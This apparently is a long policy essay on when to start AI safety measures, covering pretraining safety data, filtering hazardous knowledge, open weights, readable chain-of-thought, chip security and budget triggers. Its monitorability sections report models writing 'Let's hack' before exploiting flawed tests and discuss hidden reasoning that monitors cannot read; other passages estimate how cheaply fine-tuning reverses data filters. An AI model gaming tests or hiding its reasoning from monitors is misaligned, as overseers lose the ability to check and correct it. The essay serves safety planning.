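In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained a set of small language models to answer this question, each with 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens of training data. To make the safety material, they had another AI model rewrite harmful web pages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger, turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and inserted a special tag in harmful passages.

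Depending on the model, this material first appeared in the training data at the start of pretraining, after 20 percent of it, after 60 percent, or never. Until it did, the model trained only on safe text.

The researchers then generated answers in two ways. In ordinary generation, the model picked each token from the ten most probable. In safety-aware generation, it developed ten candidate answers in parallel and repeatedly discarded the half with the highest predicted probability of the harmful tag. The table shows which start gave the safest results.

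| Test | Ordinary generation | Safety-aware generation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After training to follow instructions | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on math problems | About 20% | 0% |
| Against prompts that software had optimized to defeat refusals | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of all straight after pretraining. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may benefit from learning general language before safety lessons, but that the tag works best when the model has all of pretraining to learn what it means.

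An early start did not seem to make the models less capable. Their average score on seven standard tests was 37.2 percent with a start at 0%, 36.7 percent at 20%, 35.6 percent at 60% and 36.1 percent in the "never" condition. Under ordinary generation, early-start models were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which added invented documents about AI to the usual training text, reports only a marginal effect on general abilities.

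So starting earlier is not always better, although later papers may give the impression that it is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, cites the study as showing that earlier interventions produce more robust models. That description fits the study's results for safety-aware generation much better than its other results. A developer has to decide how its model will generate answers before it can choose the best time to start the intervention.

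However, this result gives planners little extra time. In a 90-day pretraining run, safety material introduced 20% of the way through must be ready by day 18, and material introduced at 60% must be ready by day 54. A developer that is a year late will miss the run.

The study's main limit is its scale. By the usual formula (six times the parameters times the tokens), each run took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/1,600 of the EU's threshold for the most advanced models. Models given safety material from the start (0%) also saw more of it in total than models first given it at 60%. This difference in amount may explain part of the results, but not all of them, since the models that saw the most were often not the safest. The reported margins of error for ordinary generation appear to come from sampling each model's answers five times rather than from repeating pretraining, so the difference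 between starting at 20% and at 60% could be partly luck.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also remove hazardous text before pretraining so the model never learns from it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. Their filter immediately passed the pretraining documents that contained fewer than two words from a list of biological terms, which were about 92 percent of the total. In the full version, a small AI model judged the rest. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used in training, or a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. At $4 per chip-hour, that is about $11,500.

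The researchers tested the models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a later safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the missing subject, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with only the later safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon made circuit breaking ineffective but added no dangerous knowledge to the filtered models. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

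Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text are not reliably less toxic or better at refusing harmful requests. They suspect that a model needs specific documents to learn a laboratory technique, but can pick up rudeness or obedience from almost any text. This would also explain why Sam and colleagues' safe-only model did so badly, since they tested its willingness to help with harm, not its knowledge. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helps with this, so developers should use both methods if they can afford to.

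Work from 2026 supports the relative advantage of filtering but suggests that it offers little protection in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that biologists use to study proteins. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models gained only 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, against 99 percent for other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and cost no more than about $80 in computing even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100.

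These figures assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the real obstacle, and note that the documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. Filtering may therefore stop a careless or poorly equipped person, but probably not a well-funded group of experts.

A developer can strengthen the protection further, but again only during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and periodically adjusted the model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting such text. For a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to O'Brien and colleagues' model, the attacker's computing bill would rise from perhaps $50 to $1,000, which is a large improvement but still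 not much money.

### What a missed filter costs

A developer that leaves out the filter has to pretrain again to get the same protection later. At the speed in the European Commission's example, repeating a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take about 56 million H100-hours, or $225m at $4 an hour. A filter that used 0.83 percent as much computation, the share O'Brien and colleagues measured, would have cost less than $2m. Filtering beforehand is therefore worth the money if the chance of needing it is above about 1 percent. Filtering should take an even smaller share of the computation for a large model, because the computation it needs depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model being trained.

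This comparison leaves out the useful text that a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter version, which relied on the word list alone, discarded 8.4 percent of pretraining documents, including a good deal of harmless science. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing only the offending words and passages, so that a model can still learn from the rest of a textbook chapter that contains one bad paragraph. A company that sells to medical researchers may still decide that the removed knowledge is too valuable to lose.

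If a company keeps its model on its own servers, leaving a filter out of pretraining is usually tolerable. The company can check requests and answers, suspend users, and add the filter to its next pretraining run. If it starts a new run every nine months, it waits nine months at most. Paying for an extra run sooner is hard to justify unless the server-side checks are failing.

### Weights that anyone can download

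None of those remedies works once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer has no more control over downloaded copies than over stolen ones. The developer can publish a corrected version, and most honest users may switch to it, but anyone who wants the dangerous ability will keep the old one. A court can order the developer to take down the original file, but it can't find every copy on private computers in dozens of countries.

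Publication also has benefits. Independent researchers can study the model and repair its faults, and control of the technology is less concentrated in a few companies. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models for these reasons, though they held back the text they had filtered out. A published model, like a stolen one, matters less once better models appear, unless its dangerous knowledge remains rare.

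The developer of an open model must therefore filter the training data before pretraining starts, and must discover any failure of the filter before releasing the weights. The developer can allow more time for testing by first offering the model through its own servers for a few months. If testers find a serious problem in that time, the developer can withdraw the model. The wait also delays the benefits of open weights.

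### Reasoning that people can read

How a model reasons is another design choice that is hard to reverse. Before answering a difficult question, a current model usually writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to jotting down the working of a math problem, because a model can get only so far in a single pass of computation.

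*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, explains why it is useful for safety that models reason in writing. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, the result of a long calculation can return to the start of the network only as written tokens. A model therefore has to write out some of its reasoning on hard enough tasks, and people can usually understand it because models learn from human writing. Models about to exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack", and people reading the reasoning have also found broken tests. The check is incomplete because a model can do some reasoning without writing it down, but few other methods show what a model is trying to do before it acts.

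Korbak and colleagues worried that new model designs would leave no written reasoning for people to read. A model can feed its internal numbers back into itself instead of words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while an internal state of thousands of numbers can carry far more, so a model might reason this way in fewer steps and with less computation.

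In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had improved its Astra model with a technique that also made less of the model's thinking visible. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, identified the technique as "recurrent depth", in which a model passes information through some of its layers repeatedly before writing anything. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this, and its chief scientist said the company is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable.

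OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the model's release on September 3, acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. The lower count is good news, but it is harder to interpret when monitors can learn less from the model's reasoning. So far, Astra still writes a chain of thought, but it can now do much more without one.

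### Why a return could be expensive

Suppose hidden reasoning would save a company $1bn a year in computing. The company gives up that saving if it stays with written reasoning. If it switches and later goes back, it loses the same saving and may also have to pretrain a new model and withdraw products that depend on abilities the old design lacked. Customers could move to rivals that kept hidden reasoning. As with weight security, the company would pay and other people would get most of the benefit.

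If all the leading developers returned together to models that write out their reasoning, none would lose customers to the others. But they would have to agree to do it, and each would need a way to check that the others had done it, since outsiders can't normally see how a model is built. An agreement is easier to reach while all the leading models still write out much of their reasoning and no company has built its business on hiding it.

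Returning to readable reasoning would not always require a new pretraining run. Researchers have fine-tuned small existing models to reason in hidden states, and further fine-tuning might teach them to write out their reasoning again. The change is harder to undo when it is part of the architecture. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers measure how readable a model's reasoning is during training and go back to an earlier saved version if readability falls, which wastes a few weeks of computing instead of a whole model.

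### How much would be lost?

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) compared written and hidden reasoning directly, using versions of one model with a billion parameters. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user saying what she thinks the answer is, so they knew when the hint had changed the answer. Monitors then had to detect such changes from a single attempt. Some read the reasoning, using a rough translation back into words when it was hidden, and others examined the model's internal numbers.

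The table gives the monitors' scores on question sets they were not trained on. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Kind of reasoning | Math, from text | Math, from internals | General questions, from text | General questions, from internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Hidden (CODI method) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Hidden (SIM-CoT method) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

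Written reasoning did best in every column, but the kind of task usually made a larger difference. When a model followed a hint in math, its working often visibly contradicted its answer, whereas a model can give plausible support for almost any answer to a general question. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written.

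This is encouraging but weak evidence about leading models. The study covered one small model and two kinds of task, used models the researchers had trained to follow hints, and did not test recurrent depth. The best monitors also needed many labeled examples of the behavior they were meant to detect. A person reading plain text can notice problems nobody had thought to look for, which is the hardest advantage to replace.

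### Training for readability

Developers may be able to restore some readability after losing it. In October, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, first trained a model of about 120 billion parameters to shorten its reasoning, which saved computing but left out steps that a reader would need. They then rewarded reasoning that made the model's own answer easier to predict. Leaving out an adjustment for the answer's length, the reward was:

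Reward = log(p ÷ m)

Here p is the probability of the answer given the reasoning that led to it, and m is the answer's average probability across several attempts at the same question. If p is 0.8 and m is 0.2, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. If the reasoning doesn't change the answer's probability, the reward is zero.

On a set of difficult science questions, this recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability and kept 80 percent of the token savings. On two other sets, it recovered 42 and 24 percent. The original loss was small, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale scored by another AI model. Anwar and colleagues say that further work is needed to test whether the gains survive continued training.

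Their method makes a decline in written reasoning look less permanent, so noticing it late does less harm. But the method works on text, so it can't help much once a model has stopped relying on text for hard problems.

### Making the trend visible

In November 2026, Davies and Bearman proposed in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers publish five indicators with each major model. From 21 candidates, they chose one indicator for each condition that monitoring depends on.

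| Condition | What the developer would provide |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning exists, and hard tasks need it | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw text and to relevant details of the model's design |
| People can read it | A readability score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects what the model actually computed | Scores on several different tests of this |
| Monitors catch harmful behavior | The share they miss in standard tests |
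| The text adds to what actions alone reveal | Detection rates with and without the text |

Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published some of the five indicators, but none had published all of them. Each indicator had been reported by at least one company, which suggests that reporting all five is practical. The companies use different tests, so outsiders can't yet compare their models.

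Disclosure could also give each developer some assurance that its rivals are still working to keep their models readable, but it doesn't oblige anyone to do so. OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline, received much criticism and released the model anyway. A firm promise to preserve written reasoning would be stronger, though Korbak and colleagues warn that it might rule out better safety methods, including some that train the reasoning itself.

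The indicators cost little compared with a new pretraining run, and developers can include them in the safety reports they already publish. They are also more useful if developers start soon. A company that first measures readability in 2028 won't be able to tell how far it has fallen since 2026, unless it has kept its old models and can still run them.

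## Putting the measures in order

A planner who has estimated the cost of delay for each measure still has to fit them all into one budget and schedule. To compare the measures, the planner has to assume they are all needed by the same date.

### Latest start dates for March 2028

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. Such a system would be very valuable to a thief and could speed up work on even more capable models, so the calculations below use March 2028 as the assumed deadline for working protection. The date is a company's target and could easily be wrong, but a planner can redo the calculations for any other date.

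The table subtracts published lead times from the need date, with no safety margin. The first two lead times come from Scher and Thiergart. The third comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for deployment. The fourth is a goal rather than an estimate. In May 2025, Thiergart said the SL5 Task Force wanted companies to be able to deploy SL5 within three years.

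| Measure | Lead time | Latest start for March 2028 | Latest start for March 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure processor beside existing chips | 1–3 years | March 2025 to March 2027 | March 2029 to March 2031 |
| New chip | 2–5 years | March 2023 to March 2026 | March 2027 to March 2030 |
| New chip, slower estimate | 5.5–8 years | March 2020 to September 2022 | March 2024 to September 2026 |
| Ability to deploy SL5 | 3 years | March 2025 | March 2029 |
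| Switch to SL5, once prepared | 6 months | September 2027 | September 2031 |

As of December 2026, a secure processor can be ready by March 2028 only if it takes little longer than the shortest estimate. A new chip can't be ready by then, since even a two-year project begun in January 2027 would finish ten months late. The SL5 Task Force started in March 2025 with a three-year goal, so it would finish in March 2028 with no time to spare, and companies still have to do most of the building.

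The last column uses a later need date, 2032. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (2026) cites a simple forecast by METR in which AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by then. The later date reverses the order of the secure processor and the new chip. The processor comes first for 2028 because it is the only one of the two that might still be ready in time. If the need date is 2032, work on the processor can wait until at least March 2029, but work on a chip that takes five years has to start within about three months.

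On the slower estimate, it is already too late to develop a new chip even for a 2032 deadline. That estimate may overstate how long deployment takes, because newly released chips quickly come to provide most of the world's computing power if sales keep growing as they have. *Hardware-Level Governance* gives another reason to hurry: governments can require new chip functions only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, a situation it predicts will last until some point between 2032 and 2036.

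Logs, compute records and a data filter are just as urgent if automated researchers arrive later, because their deadlines don't depend on that date.

### Fitting the starts into a budget

Suppose a developer has $100m to spend on safety measures this year and about the same next year. It has six candidates, and its staff have estimated what a year's wait would add to the price and the expected harm. (The figures are invented.)

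| Candidate | Price this year | Cost of waiting a year | Cost of waiting per dollar of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and compute records | $5m | $20m | 4 |
| Security features in the next chip order | $15m | $60m | 4 |
| Room for shielding in a new building | $60m | $180m | 3 |
| Filter for the next training run | $10m | $15m | 1.5 |
| Shielding an existing site | $80m | $100m | 1.25 |
| One format for old logs | $20m | –$10m | –0.5 |

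The developer should start at the top of the last column. The first four candidates cost $90m, and postponing the existing site costs $100m. If staff had started with the existing site because it would prevent the most harm, they would have had money left for only the logs and the chip features, and postponing the new building and the filter would have cost $195m.

Large measures can make this ranking unreliable, because a budget may cover two small measures but not the next large one. The planner should then compare a few combinations. Here, the last $10m could pay for surveys and drawings for the existing site. The common log format can wait, since AI will probably make the conversion cheaper.

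### The measures side by side

Real planners rarely have figures this complete. In the next table, M marks an entry based on a count or a recorded event, and J marks a judgment, including experts' estimates of lead times. The last column contains recommendations, so it has no marks.

| Measure | Lead time | Growth of the installed base | Loss nobody can recover | Chance of choosing the wrong design | Cheapest step that keeps the option open |
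|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 weight security | About 3 years (J) | Fast (J) | High: stolen weights (J) | Medium (J) | Leave room in the next building |
| Secure processor | 1–3 years (J) | Computing power sold doubles every 9 months (M) | Low (J) | High (J) | Build and attack a prototype |
| New chip functions | 2–5 years (J) | The same (M) | Low (J) | High (J) | Ask for them before the next design is final |
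| Register of chip owners | Months (J) | The same (M) | 4.5 of 20.2 million chips not traced to a company (M) | Low (J) | Record the buyer of each serial number |
| Compute accounts | Weeks (J) | Moderate (J) | High: speeds and token counts (J) | Low for records, high for thresholds (J) | Keep raw records |
| Agent logs | Months (J) | Fast (J) | High: actions and permissions (J) | Low for contents, medium for format (J) | Record every tool call |
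| Agent identities | Years (J) | MCP downloads quadrupled in 2026 (M) | Medium (J) | High: MCP reversed its advice on registration in 16 months (M) | Give each agent an ID and leave room in messages |
| Filtered training data | Months (J) | None until the developer publishes the weights (J) | High after publication (J) | Medium (J) | Test a filter on a small model |
| Readable reasoning | Months (J) | Moderate (J) | Medium: a baseline for comparison (J) | Medium (J) | Measure readability in every model |

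Only six of the 36 scores are based on measurements, and three of those use the same figure. Most of the others could be wrong by one step (medium instead of high, for example) without changing the order much, because the order depends mainly on which losses are permanent and which events set a deadline.

As of December 2026, logs, raw compute records and the register of chip buyers should come first, because they are cheap, unlikely to be badly designed, and can't be created retroactively for events that went unrecorded. Next come the steps that depend on someone else's schedule: the next building, chip design, pretraining run and protocol release. Each step may be small, but it becomes more expensive if it misses its deadline, such as when the concrete sets or the chip design goes to the factory.

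Research on secure processors and chip functions should start at the same time, because it has the longest lead times and the greatest risk of a bad design. A common log format, detailed identity rules and new compute thresholds can wait for more experience. The switch to SL5 can also wait, but only if the developer has made the slow preparations.

### Measures that depend on one another

A measure sometimes has to start early because another measure depends on it. *How to Catch a GPU* separates tracking new chips from finding hidden ones. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement begins. Otherwise, they have to keep searching for newly diverted chips.

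The search also becomes harder as training needs less computing power. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming specific companies, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Chip sellers may know more than the public does, so they could help fill some of these gaps.

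Rules about how a company may use a model depend on weight security. Inspectors can monitor every copy while the weights stay in a few known buildings, but not after a theft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that keeping the weights contained may be the only chance to monitor their use.

A dependency also moves the latest start date earlier. Suppose a secure processor takes 18 months to develop, but its designers first need a test cluster that takes six months to obtain. To have the processor by March 2028, someone had to order the cluster by March 2026. IFP calls access to advanced hardware a major bottleneck for this research and estimates that an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars.

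Some measures conflict with each other. IFP recommends building one data center that outsiders can verify and a separate one that can withstand state attackers, because devices that let outsiders check the chips may also give attackers a way in. A planner who expects one building to serve both purposes may end up paying for a second. The conflict matters less in existing commercial data centers, because none is close to SL5.

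### Triggers for the expensive step

Starting part of a measure now gains time, but someone has to decide when to fund the rest. For a secure inference data center, IFP cites RAND estimates of $37m to $50m for a proof of concept and $277m to $345m for a full version. RAND's summary of its design doesn't include these figures. A government could build the proof of concept now, for about a seventh of the cost of the full version, and agree in advance what would lead it to build the full version.

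IFP proposes a similar arrangement for automated AI research. Government and industry would decide beforehand which activities become too dangerous at what level. A company that passed that level would move staff and chips to safety research, defenses for society or useful applications of existing models.

A trigger is less open to dispute if it names the test, the score and the person who decides. IFP gives one example, which it does not offer as a proposal, of an AI system that develops efficient attacks on a major, widely used encryption system. Officials could argue for weeks about whether the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed on December 5 met that threshold.

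It also has to go off early enough. Before June 2026, OpenAI's research agents worked fewer total hours than its human researchers. By mid-August they worked 3.1 days for every human workday. Suppose a company believes that a ratio of 100 would be dangerous, that the ratio triples every two and a half months, and that its switch to SL5 takes six months. The ratio would grow about 14-fold during the switch:

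Trigger level = danger level ÷ growth during the lead time = 100 ÷ 3^(6/2.5) ≈ 7

The company would therefore have to start at a ratio of about seven, while the danger still looked remote. OpenAI cautions that such measures are hard to interpret, so a company should combine several, including how often agents succeed at research tasks.

OpenAI's experience shows that a trigger can work quickly. On August 7, early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. OpenAI then restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent.

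But computing power for other models rose, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. The restriction changed which models OpenAI worked on but hardly reduced the total computing power it used. That may be all a company wants from a security trigger. An agreement meant to slow research also has to cover what happens to the chips, as IFP's does.

### What published lists put first

IFP's 23 recommendations begin with transparency about automated research. Next comes government expertise, including at least $84m a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government. Checks on computing power come later, followed by defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics, a longer American lead over China, and preparations for international cooperation. IFP does not rank the recommendations, but it chose them by five criteria. Each should:

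- target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse

These criteria mostly limit the losses from being wrong. They favor what RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls "no regret" investments, which are useful whether or not a particular risk appears. None of them measures how much a year's delay would add to a measure's cost. IFP recommends a consortium that would set a deadline for each verification technology, which could provide the schedule these criteria lack. Such a schedule is clearly needed, since by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on this technology.

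*AI Security Priorities* shows how much an order depends on the scoring. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated projects for importance, and seven others rated the effort involved. The researchers then calculated cost-effectiveness:

Cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1))

A national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI ranked first for importance. An online library of security advice ranked first for cost-effectiveness, although its importance score was less than a fifth of the strategy's. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect weights and code while a chip is working on them, ranked fourth for importance but had the lowest cost-effectiveness score of the 20 projects with published scores, about a hundredth of the library's.

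The formula suits a newcomer looking for a neglected project. But it has no term for lead time, so it can rank a library that somebody could build in any year far above hardware that takes years to develop. It also lowers a project's score when others are already working on it, even if they will finish too late.

Other lists do take timing into account. Scher and Thiergart identify the mechanisms that a government could not set up quickly even with strong political support. Winter and Bullock start with government capacity for much the same reason. *Hardware-Level Governance* recommends starting now on shared standards for chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers and security specifications for hardware. For mechanisms that nobody has built yet, it advises governments to fund research rather than pass laws that assume the mechanisms exist. Its advice fits the comparison table best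 because it separates starting early from committing early to one design.

### A register of postponed work

Even a good schedule postpones many measures, and staff may forget about them. *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026) proposes a register to keep track of "safety debt", which it defines as the cost of closing the gaps between the safety approach an AI system has and the one it needs. The idea comes from "technical debt" in software engineering, which is the future work that programmers create when they take a shortcut. Developers would record each gap in the register on a structured "debt card".

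A useful scheduling card would include the dates and prices from the earlier tables. A developer that postponed shielding for one hall might write that the job costs $80m now and $240m once the chips are installed, that work must start by March 2027, and that the head of infrastructure is responsible. The card would also name the trigger for starting sooner and the date of the next review. If the review date passes without a decision, the board should hear about it.

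Safety debt is harder to manage than a loan. According to the paper, a system's abilities and uses change unpredictably, closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, and attackers or the AI itself may exploit the gap. Most of the harm also falls on people outside the company. A company therefore can't predict how fast the debt will grow, and some gaps, such as a missing log, can never be closed later. The register would also show anyone who obtained it where the company is weak, so it needs good protection.

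### How the order can fail

The most common mistake is probably to treat every measure as urgent. Each has supporters who know its risks well and lose nothing by calling it urgent. A planner can ask them to name the event after which their measure will cost much more, and to say which other measure they would postpone to fund it. If they can't name an event, the measure can probably wait until the next review.

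Another problem is that the people who can act early often don't pay for the delay. A construction manager who leaves out stronger floors saves money this year, and a different department pays for the retrofit. The company's board can correct this by charging the expected retrofit cost to the project that leaves the feature out. The mismatch is larger between organizations. A chip maker, for example, would have to design a safety function that mainly benefits the public and that its customers may not want, so getting it built takes purchase contracts, public funding or a legal requirement.

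A company may also take the cheap first step and never take the second. For example, it may leave room for shielding, mention the space in every safety report and never install the shielding. The empty space gives no protection, but it may make people at the company feel safer. To make this less likely, the company can set aside money for the second step when it approves the first, and commit to publishing its reasons if the trigger is met and it does not take the second step.

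Finally, people may treat a missed date as a reason to give up. New chip functions can't be ready for March 2028, but they will still be needed after that. A three-year project begun in January 2027 would finish 22 months late and then protect every chip made afterward. Waiting longer would mean more chips without those functions. Giving up makes sense only when the measure has nothing left to protect, as with a data filter for a model whose weights are already public. Even then, the developer can use the filter on its next model.
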